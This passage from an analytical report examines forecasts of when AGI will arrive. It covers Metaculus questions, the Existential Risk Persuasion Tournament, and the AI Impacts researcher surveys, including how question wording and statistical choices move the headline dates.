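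The earlier closing date improves the incentives, though the reward for a correct long-term forecast is still modest. Scores depend on a question's scheduled length, so a perfect forecast held for ten years, from the opening day until a resolution in November 2030, would earn about 31 points under the new schedule, compared with about 10 under the old one.

The 75% minimum on MMLU was removed some time between early 2025 and February 2026, which made the question's criteria slightly easier to meet. If the robot requirement is the main obstacle, this change would hardly affect the date.

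The forecast moved from February 2033 to November 2030 in about four months, the largest move in the table since the slide of 2025, although no system had built the model car in that time. The weak AGI date also moved earlier over those months, and OpenAI's mathematical results may have affected both if the latest reading is from September or October. Rapid progress in mathematics could bring robots forward indirectly if AI speeds up research in general, but forecasters who reasoned this way were making a large assumption about how quickly success in intellectual work leads to success in physical work.

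### The gap between weak and general AI

The gap between the weak and strong AGI medians shows roughly how much longer forecasters expect AI to need to pass the harder tests. It was three to four years in February 2025, over six years that October, and a little over three in the latest reading.

The gap depends on more than the conditions the strong AGI question adds, because that question also lacks the two most awkward parts of the weak one, Montezuma's Revenge and the clause about SAT exams in the training data. A system could therefore satisfy the strong question first, and a delay caused by the old Atari game shrinks the gap without bringing general AI any closer. This happened between mid-October 2025 and June 2026, when the gap shrank by 18 months, ten because the weak AGI date moved later and eight because the strong date moved earlier. In the later narrowing, both dates moved earlier,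 the strong one by 27 months and the weak one by less than ten.

In October 2025, the median for weakly general AI was August 2027, the median for the long Turing test was 21 months later, and the median for general AI was another 53 months after that. Roughly, then, the harder conversation accounts for less than a third of the gap between weakly general and general AI, and the robot accounts for most of the rest. This split is only a guide because medians from different crowds do not strictly add up.

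In a companion question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), Metaculus forecasters estimate the number of months from the weaker milestone to superintelligence, which usually means AI that is better than the best people at practically everything. The median was 42.2 months in November 2024, 29.9 in July 2025 and 32.6 in October 2025. In the latest reading, 357 forecasters gave a median of 28.1 months, with quartiles of 8.45 and 117. The range is wide because some forecasters expect almost no delay while others expect a very long one. In July 2025, forecasters as a group gave a 12.1% chance to a delay of more than 600 months, or fifty years.

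Adding 28.1 months to the weak AGI median of September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. It would be odd for superintelligence to arrive before a system that can assemble a model car. The January 2030 date is not a proper forecast, because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians, and fewer than a fifth as many people answered the question about superintelligence. Some of them may also have imagined a superintelligence without a body. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to combine Metaculus dates into a single timeline.

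### Nearly the same tests, a different crowd

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another group about a very similar set of conditions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had forecast shorter-run questions accurately in earlier tournaments. Over four months they discussed risks to humanity in teams, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI timelines with the institute.

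One question was when a unified system would first pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level problems from APPS, and learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. These are Barnett's conditions with the Atari game in place of the model car. The median superforecaster's date was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The median expert's was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. On the day the tournament forecasts closed, the Metaculus forecast for Barnett's question, which included the robotic model car task, was 2040.

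The superforecasters' question did not require robotics, yet their median date was twenty years later than the one on Metaculus. The difference in wording can hardly explain this gap, unless they thought an Atari game was much harder for AI than building a car. Both forecasts date from a month before ChatGPT's release, so the release cannot explain the gap either.

The tournament teams' written arguments offer a better explanation. One team said its members disagreed because some extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while others took a longer view, in which about 75 years of AI research had produced many over-optimistic predictions. Other forecasters doubted that larger models would be enough and expected AGI to need a fundamental breakthrough. A forecaster who starts from the long history of missed predictions will reach a late date even with the same list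 of tests.

One of the tournament's teams noted that the Metaculus date for AGI had fallen by 15 years in recent months, to 2042. Some argued for deferring to it, but the rest evidently gave it less weight. How the forecasters were selected probably matters too. People choose to forecast on a Metaculus question about AGI, often because they already follow AI closely, while the tournament recruited its superforecasters for their general record and also asked them about pandemics and nuclear war. At most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered this question, so replacing a few of them could have shifted the median by years.

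These dates are old and should not be compared with the latest Metaculus reading as if they were a current forecast. The superforecasters' interval left only a 5% chance of success before 2035, and a model met the question-answering condition within two years. In October 2026 Todd judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the tournament's superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered all the tournament's subjects.

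### Whether the tests add up to AGI

Critics complain that a system could satisfy question 5121 without deserving to be called AGI. The prediction market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve Yes if its creator finds it absurd to call the system that satisfies the question AGI. As a rough standard, the creator asks whether any fundamental limitation would stop the system from running a company or developing new medicines, given enough computing power and resources. The market stood at 76%, but only a handful of people had traded in it, so the figure is very weak evidence.

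None of the tests requires a system to manage a project for months while the goals change and without written steps to follow. The exam questions and short programming problems take minutes, the conversation takes two hours, and the car has to be built successfully only once, from a complete set of instructions. *Forecasting AGI* made a similar point about the models of early 2025, which did very well on graduate-level science questions but could not replace remote workers.

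Defenders of the question can point to the rule about a unified system and to the Turing test. A developer could train a model specifically for MMLU, APPS and one kind of assembly, but an adversarial judge can bring up any subject for two hours. To pass, a system would need broad knowledge and some ability to learn during the conversation. This is a good reply to the charge that the tests are narrow, but passing the Turing test would not show that a system can carry out long projects, because a person can talk convincingly for two hours about running a company without being able to run one.

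The tournament suggests that forecasters see a large difference between passing such tests and AGI in a fuller sense. In a survey after it ended, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of only 13% that AGI, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as much, would exist by 2070. Yet the median date for passing the four tests was 2060. Some of the difference may come from physical work, which the tests did not include, and most of the 78 had not answered the question about the tests. Even so, the two answers are hard to reconcile unless many superforecasters expected a machine to pass all four tests decades before it could take over people's jobs.

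The criteria can also be too strict. An AI that could do all purely intellectual work would change the world even if it could not handle physical objects, but question 5121 would stay open. The forecast date could therefore be too early as an estimate of when AI could replace every worker and too late as an estimate of when it could automate research.

Barnett had doubts about the criteria within two years of writing them. In the LessWrong comment, Barnett called them "out of date" and recommended the long Turing test as a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI. In October 2025, the median date forecast under that definition was more than four years earlier than the median for question 5121.

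## The AI Impacts surveys of researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI researchers have tended to give later dates than the forecasters on Metaculus. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in the summer of 2022 gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That October, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040. Some of the difference probably comes from the questions, because doing every task is much harder than passing the four tests in Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question.

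Katja Grace has led AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The best-known figure from the series is probably the median forecast of 2047 from the October 2023 survey.

### Who answers

AI Impacts writes to every recent author it can reach at certain venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main conferences on machine learning. In 2023 the team added a third machine learning conference (ICLR), two conferences that cover AI more broadly (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). The mailing list grew to around 20,000 people.

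The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. About 15% of the people contacted in 2023 answered at least one question, and nearly all of them finished the survey. A respondent could be a senior professor, an engineer at a technology company or a student with one accepted paper.

AI Impacts pays people who reply. In 2023 it paid $50 each to about 2,000 people in many countries, roughly $100,000 in total. It also announces the survey in advance and sends reminders, which seem to raise the response rate more than anything else. In 2022 the rate was 8–9% with every combination of logos the team tried on the invitation, and repeated reminders typically raise it to about 17%.

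The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts keeps the description vague to avoid hearing mainly from people with strong opinions about the dangers of AI, although some response bias surely remains. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom were more open in their earlier survey from 2012–13, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They told the 100 most cited researchers in the field that the results would go into Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

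The survey contains far more questions than anyone could answer in the 15 minutes it takes, so AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. In 2023, on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, although some readers have taken the small number of answers to a question as a sign that people skipped it. The question people skipped most often was how many years it would take before machines could do the job of an AI researcher, and 90% of those who saw it answered.

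Respondents are also randomly assigned a question about one of the two headline milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL). The two dates therefore come from different people, but the random groups should hold much the same opinions about AI, so a large gap between the dates must come mainly from the questions. The question format is random too. Some respondents give the year by which a milestone has a given probability of arriving, while others give the probability that it arrives within a given number of years, and each person keeps the same format throughout.

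The team tests its questions on volunteers who think aloud as they answer, and it has hardly changed the wording since 2016. This consistency is the best feature of the series for anyone interested in timelines, because a change in the AI Impacts date is unlikely to come from a change in the question. Metaculus, by contrast, removed a condition from its question on general AI while forecasts were running. A different team surveyed researchers in 2019, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that this team reworded the definition of HLMI. The 2019 results therefore don't fill the gap between 2016 and 2022.

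However, AI Impacts invites a new set of authors each time, so a shift in the date could mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers answered. Sarma and colleagues point to the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as an alternative, since it surveys the same experts repeatedly and can track each person's views.

### Every task and every occupation

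AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* tells respondents that HLMI exists when unaided machines can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It counts an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL is reached when all occupations are fully automatable.

Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so surgery would count as automatable even if hospitals refused to use robot surgeons. Respondents to the HLMI question assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their dates do not account for the risk of, for example, a major war.

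The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the definition of HLMI "a very high bar" in *AI Impacts Survey*. People often forget this when they quote 2047 as the researchers' date for AGI. AI could replace every programmer, accountant and mathematician without reaching HLMI if a plumber could still fit a boiler in an old house more cheaply than a robot. AI will probably master office work and scientific research before the HLMI date, perhaps long before.

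Respondents put FAOL many decades after HLMI, apparently because the two questions lead people to think in different ways. The two sound like the same event, since an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

### How the dates have moved

The headline dates come from averaging the respondents' probability curves.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, median | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, median |
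|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | – | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | – | 2060 | – | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | – | – | – | – |

AI Impacts has published the 2024 results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The summary gives no date for either milestone. The title suggests that the dates moved earlier again, but it doesn't specify which dates or by how much. "We" could mean the researchers, compared with the year before, or AI Impacts itself. The summary also describes the 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 1,198 more respondents. It is worth quoting 2047 with its date, October 2023, and a note that AI Impacts has since run a newer survey.

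Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median forecast for HLMI moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. The remaining wait fell from 45 years to 38, but six of those seven years were the time that passed between the surveys. AI progressed quickly in this period, which included GPT-3 and programs that learned to predict the shapes of proteins. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 65% of researchers said that progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and 11% said the opposite. They seem to have expected fast progress already, so they had little reason to revise their dates when it came.

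The median then fell by thirteen years, to 2047, in the roughly fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and these releases very likely contributed to the change. Many researchers had presumably considered fluent conversation on any subject a distant goal.

The 2023 survey also drew on six venues instead of two, which might account for some of the fall, but probably not much. If half of the 2023 answers came from the added venues, and opinion at NeurIPS and ICML had stayed at 2060, the median at the added venues would have had to be around 2040 to bring the combined figure down to 2047. A gap of twenty years seems unlikely between conferences where many of the same people publish. AI Impacts did compare the results on the risk of human extinction, and widening the pool left those answers much the same.

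The FAOL median fell even further, by 48 years. This is weaker evidence of a change in opinion than its size suggests, because the FAOL median had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI median hardly moved. No development in AI in those years explains why researchers would become so much more pessimistic about automating jobs but not about automating tasks. When people estimate an event more than a century away, small differences in their answers about the near future can move the median by decades, so the HLMI series is the better guide to how opinion has changed.

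Sarma and colleagues suggest that the drop from 2061 to 2047 may just reflect forecasters' historical tendency to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year. The survey results mostly count against this, because such a habit would have kept the wait about the same and pushed the date later with every survey. Instead, the wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The last figure is within the traditional range, but a single survey cannot settle the question. The sceptical explanation would become more plausible if later surveys kept finding a wait of about 20 years.

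### A chance of about 3% a year

The 10% dates show how little the researchers as a group agreed on when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A constant chance of just under 3% a year from 2023 would give almost exactly those figures. The FAOL figures, 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, fit a constant chance of about 0.75% a year equally well.

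A constant yearly chance is an odd forecast for a technology that people are steadily improving, though it might suit an earthquake. The chance of finishing the technology should be low at first and rise as the work nears completion, and individual researchers probably do expect this. In 2016, the median answers to the FAOL question were a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200, so the chance in the second 50 years was four times the chance in the first 50. The yearly chance is steadier in the group's combined forecast because it mixes people who expect the milestone within a decade with people who expect it in the next century.

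Suppose the researchers had learned nothing since October 2023 except that HLMI had not arrived. If the chance of its arrival were the same every year, their median would still be 24 years ahead, so by the end of 2026 it would have moved from 2047 to around 2050. They have learned a great deal more, and nearly all of it should bring the date forward. But the calculation shows that the 2047 figure does not become more precise as 2047 gets closer.

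### How far researchers disagree

In its overview of the 2023 results, AI Impacts notes that individuals disagreed a lot about both milestones, even as the combined dates moved much earlier. The 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question all published at the same few venues and could have read the same papers, so familiarity with AI research evidently does not lead people to the same date.

Researchers' forecasts differ widely depending on where they come from. In the 2016 survey, respondents from Asia as a group expected HLMI within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. In 2023, people who had done their first degree in Asia still expected it earlier than the rest. There is no obvious technical reason why where someone studied should affect when machines will be able to do every task, so the gap suggests that general attitudes to technology influence the answers at least as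 much as knowledge of neural networks does.

AI Impacts concedes that researchers whose predictions differ so much must each be fairly inaccurate on average, but argues that this does not show their combined forecast is inaccurate. Averaging helps when people's errors point in different directions, but it does not reduce an error they share. The HLMI median barely moved for six years and then dropped by thirteen years, which looks like an error that many researchers shared and then noticed at the same time.

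Critics go further and say that even experts have no valid basis for predicting the future of AI, so their guesses are not worth collecting. AI Impacts replies that governments cannot avoid guessing, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on a guess about what it will do. It argues that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official making the decision. It adds that the forecasts are rough estimates and that people should not act on the exact numbers.

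That is a sensible defence of running the survey, but not much of a reason to quote "2047" on its own. The results are most useful against people who claim that the experts agree, because researchers' forecasts ranged very widely, at least as of 2023. A politician who says that no serious researcher expects human-level AI in the coming decades is wrong, as is a company that says the whole field expects it by the end of the decade.

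### Expectations of an intelligence explosion

The survey also covers the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do so faster, and progress accelerates. In 2016, respondents chose how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

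| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents in 2016 |
|---|---|
| 0–20% ("quite unlikely") | 26% |
| 21–40% ("unlikely") | 24% |
| 41–60% ("about even") | 21% |
| 61–80% ("likely") | 17% |
| 81–100% ("quite likely") | 12% |

Exactly half of the respondents gave the argument a 40% or lower chance of being right, which put the median on the line between "unlikely" and "about even". Another 29% gave it more than 60%, so it was hardly a fringe idea among researchers. The answers were spread so evenly over the five options that there was no majority view.

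*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also asked respondents for the chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically after HLMI arrived. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Thirty years is a long time if machines are already better than people at every task, including every scientific task. Respondents may have been allowing time to build factories and laboratories or run slow experiments, or they may not have fully absorbed how much the definition of HLMI assumes.

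These doubts may help explain why the survey's dates were so late. Two people who agree on when AI research will be automated could still give very different dates for HLMI. If AI learns to do that research well before it can do physical work such as nursing or plumbing, someone who expects an intelligence explosion would expect the remaining tasks to follow within a few years, while someone who doesn't might allow decades for robots to catch up.

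The answers about the explosion argument are now ten years old, and there are signs that researchers take the subject more seriously. AI Impacts found that in 2023 researchers expected machines to be able to do an AI researcher's whole job a quarter of a century earlier than they had expected in 2022. In 2026 ICML, one of the two conferences whose authors received the original survey, hosted a workshop on AI that improves itself. Neither fact shows how many researchers now accept the argument, since someone can expect AI to do research but think that shortages of computing power or the time needed for experiments would prevent a runaway acceleration.

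### The age of the answers

Even the newest AI Impacts answers date from 2024, and the results took a long time to appear. In July 2025 a forum user asked for more recent surveys in AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon" in its FAQ, written after a journal published the 2023 paper in October 2025. The answers were therefore at least nine months old before anyone outside the team could read them, whereas the 2023 results came out within about three months.

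As of December 2026, the 2024 answers are at least about two years old, and those behind the 2047 median are more than three. The respondents answered before an AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and before the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. The Metaculus median for general AI moved earlier by more than two years in about four months of 2026, so an opinion from 2024 is old for this subject.

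Researchers surveyed today would very probably give an earlier date than 2047, but how much earlier is hard to guess. Extending the thirteen-year drop of 2022–23 as a trend would be a mistake, because the date had barely changed over the previous six years of rapid progress. Success in mathematics is also weak evidence that machines will soon be able to fit boilers, and HLMI requires both.

The press reported a newer survey of AI researchers on 7 November 2026. More than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This result does not show when respondents expect AGI to arrive. Some may want a slowdown because they think AGI is a year or two away, while others may expect it much later and object to the harm that existing systems already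 do.

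## How wording and statistics move the survey date

AI Impacts' October 2023 survey supports several dates besides 2047. Over the same three weeks, random groups from one pool of researchers gave medians as early as 2040 and as late as 2116, depending on how AI Impacts asked the question. The statistical method also changes the dates, mostly those far beyond the median.

### Every task or every occupation

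In 2023 the median date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022. The gap is hard to defend as a considered opinion, since jobs are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues call it surprising and say they do not know what accounts for it.

Both questions tell respondents to ignore adoption, so Sarma and colleagues are mistaken in describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as ability. Respondents may have disregarded the instruction, though. Mowshowitz wonders whether they expected people to bar machines from at least one job.

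The answers about single jobs suggest that respondents were judging how hard the work is, rather than thinking about laws and customs. Before the FAOL question, they gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and dated that too. Someone thinking about laws and customs would presumably put surgeons near the end. But respondents gave AI researchers a later date than surgeons, although no law reserves AI research for people and AI companies are keen to automate it. The jobs they named were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or the sciences (77), ahead of healthcare (56), perhaps partly because respondents favoured their own kind of work.

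Another difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the FAOL dates may include the risk of a catastrophe. Adamczewski (2024) reran the original analysis in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found a 20% chance of FAOL by 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already above 50%. If the two milestones are the same event, disruption could explain this gap by itself only if respondents expected it to prevent at least 60% of the arrivals otherwise due by 2051. Few people are that pessimistic, so the assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

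The earlier questions about single jobs are a better explanation. A respondent who has just named the last job to go, and dated it eighty years ahead, cannot consistently give an earlier date for all jobs. Nobody prompts the HLMI respondents to think of the hardest task, so they can easily read "every task" as "nearly everything". The order of the questions can't be the full explanation, however, because the dates respondents gave for surgeons and AI researchers were later than the date for HLMI, and they gave them before anyone asked about the last job. AI Impacts also asked when AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the median date was later than the one for HLMI, even though HLMI by definition includes mathematics.

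People seem to give later dates for one particular hard thing than for everything at once. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording that should make no difference. The job questions that come first probably strengthen it. AI Impacts could measure how much they strengthen it by asking a random group the full automation of labor (FAOL) question without them.

On this account, the FAOL respondents took the word "every" more seriously, but their date is not necessarily better, because thinking about hard cases did not make researchers good at predicting when AI would manage them. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, more than twenty years before the median date.

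Another method also supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If each area continued at the same rate, the median one would reach human level 19 years after the survey, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This evidence is rough because the median respondent had worked in the area for only five years, and nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

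Mowshowitz would take 2047 as the researchers' view and treat 2116 as meaningless except for comparison with answers from other years' surveys. That is about right for a reader who wants a date for AGI in the usual sense. But quoting 2047 alone hides how easily the same researchers could have given a much later date.

### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

AI Impacts asks every timing question in two formats. In one, respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate the year for each. In the other, respondents get three periods and estimate the probability for each. The periods are usually 10, 20 and 50 years, but the HLMI question uses 40 instead of 50. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts has kept it so that the results stay comparable.

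In the 2023 survey, people asked for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of arriving put the 50% point at 2040. People asked for the chance of HLMI by a given year put it at 2057, 17 years later. The headline date of 2047 combines the two groups, which were similar in size.

The effect is also visible in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. Adamczewski lists the median response to each question.

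| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 20 years, but people asked for the probability that it would arrive within 20 years typically said 30%. The format has a similar effect on much narrower questions. For the job of retail salesperson, the median view among people who gave probabilities was a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of people who gave years chose an earlier date for a 50% chance.

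A plausible reason is that the first format presupposes that the milestone will be reached. Someone asked when the chance will reach 90% has little room to doubt that it will, whereas someone given a list of years can enter 0% for all of them. The list may also suggest that waits of several decades are normal. Neither format is obviously better. The problem affects Metaculus forecasters less because they draw a whole curve and can see both the years and the probabilities, while AI Impacts' respondents type numbers into boxes and never see the curve that analysts fit to them.

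The question format does not explain why the HLMI date moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

### Turning three answers into one curve

The AI Impacts team fits a gamma distribution, a type of curve suited to waiting times, to each respondent's three answers. The probability density at *t* years is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ), where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it over time. The team chooses the values of *k* and *θ* that minimise the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's. It then averages everyone's cumulative curves year by year.

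In a survey with only three respondents, an optimist might have a median of 5 years, a moderate 20 and a sceptic 80. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that each person's forecast follows an exponential curve, which is a gamma curve with *k* = 1. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−t/m), where *m* is the person's median.

| Years from now | Optimist | Moderate | Sceptic | Average of the three | Middle of the three |
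|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 29% | 8% | 38% | 29% |
| 17 | 91% | 45% | 14% | 50% | 45% |
| 20 | 94% | 50% | 16% | 53% | 50% |
| 66 | 100% | 90% | 44% | 78% | 90% |
| 142 | 100% | 99% | 71% | 90% | 99% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 17 years and 90% after about 142. The median curve, which takes the middle probability in each year, is the moderate's curve, and reaches 50% after 20 years and 90% after 66. Averaging instead of taking the median therefore brings the 50% point forward by only about three years but more than doubles the wait for 90%. At first the optimist pulls the average up. Later the optimist and the moderate are both close to 100% and can't go much higher, so the sceptic holds the average down.

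Averaging makes sense if each respondent is equally likely to be right, because the sceptic's late dates should then get a third of the weight. The median makes more sense if many extreme answers are careless. Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

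Averaging the years does not work because AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years. Among people who gave years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years. Fewer than one "never" per hundred answers is enough to produce that mean.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In the real data, as in the invented example, the averaged curve starts above the median curve and ends below it. This holds for HLMI, FAOL and all four single jobs. Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses the median curve and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight.

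| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The rerun of the original method puts the FAOL median at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The pooled curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than the curve for either milestone does under the original method. The change from averages to medians caused this by cutting off the long tail. Pooling alone could not have, since a mixture of two averaged curves always lies between them.

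The gamma curve misrepresents some respondents' answers but has very little effect on the headline date. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points, and Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with more flexible curves that match all three points exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

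The disagreement that a single curve hides is more serious. The middle half of respondents gave the pooled milestone anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of arriving by 2048. For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, answers clustered near 0% and near 100%. A combined chance of about 50% around that time is mostly an average of two groups, and few people in either would give that estimate. The researchers may not realise how divided they are. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% said "a lot".

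Pooling the two milestones is harder to justify than reporting the range of answers. Adamczewski argues for pooling them because readers will remember only one number, and two separate results let them pick the one they like. A small check of twenty articles that cited the survey supports this. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only HLMI. Adamczewski also points out that AI Impacts already pools the two answer formats, so it can't object to pooling in principle.

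That is a fair reply, but the two cases differ. Both formats are ways to get the same forecast of the same event, and there is no strong reason to prefer one. HLMI and FAOL have different definitions and lead-up questions, and there are reasons to trust the HLMI date more. The pooled date of 2073 doesn't correspond to any question AI Impacts asked. Quoting both medians instead takes only a few more words.

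Ben Weinstein-Raun, a co-author of the 2023 paper, announced the reanalysis in December 2024 in a short AI Impacts post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which adds no new results. AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for later surveys. If a newer date differs from 2047, the difference could therefore come from a change in statistical method rather than in expert opinion, unless both dates were calculated the same way.

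### Who answers the survey

The 2023 survey's response rate of about 15% is normal for such a large mailing. In AI Impacts' FAQ of October 2025, Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to over 20,000 people was around 10%. A larger recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. But a normal response rate does not rule out bias, so it is more useful to know how the people who answered differ from those who didn't.

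The team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and people in industry were 61% as common. Researchers with 1,000 or more citations responded at 69% of the average rate. Most of these differences probably have little effect on the forecast date. Women made up only about a tenth of either sample, and the difference Grace and colleagues report in their answers concerns risk, with women expecting less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on HLMI dates.

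People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, but their response rate was only 84% of the base rate. They made up about 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question, and correcting for their lower response rate would raise this to about 46%. That would bring the combined date forward by roughly one year, much less than the 17-year gap between the two answer formats.

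Critics more often suspect that researchers who worry about AI are keener to answer. Grace thinks this is probably true of AI safety researchers, some of whom wrote in to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. Strong self-selection can distort a result. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median audience member at a Harvard University event on the dangers of AI put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 40–60% before the event. AI Impacts' respondents had given a median of 5% on a very similar question. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but much of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

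Grace replies that AI Impacts' respondents had little chance to self-select in this way. The invitation did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who opened the survey answered nothing, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. These replies apply to timing as well as risk, because people who don't know what a survey is about can't easily join or avoid it because of their opinions.

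Grace's strongest reply is only about risk. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, so worried specialists cannot be the cause of that figure. This does not settle timing, because a researcher can be relaxed about AI and still expect HLMI very soon. Grace gives no matching HLMI date for this group, but anyone could check it using the anonymised answers that AI Impacts has published.

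Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, which limits how much they could have shifted the survey date. Even if all of them were certain of HLMI by 2047 and none belonged in the sample, removing them would lower the chance of HLMI by 2047 from 50% to 46% and move the median roughly three to five years later. Their real effect must be smaller, since they can't all have been certain. This calculation doesn't rule out a slight bias among the other 92%, however. Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to find out whether the extra respondents answer differently.

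### Researchers as forecasters

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might forecast badly, because forecasting is a different skill from AI research. The 2023 answers contain some signs of this. Of 2,752 respondents, 206 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, even though the chance that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. AI Impacts discarded those answers.

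The remaining forecasts are also inconsistent with one another. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, while HLMI moved earlier by 13 years and FAOL by 48. Compared with 2016, researchers had moved 15 of 18 tasks later but had moved HLMI, which includes every task, earlier. They would not produce this pattern if they worked out the date for HLMI from the dates for its parts. More likely, they answer the distant questions from a general impression of how fast AI is moving, and ChatGPT changed that impression a great deal.

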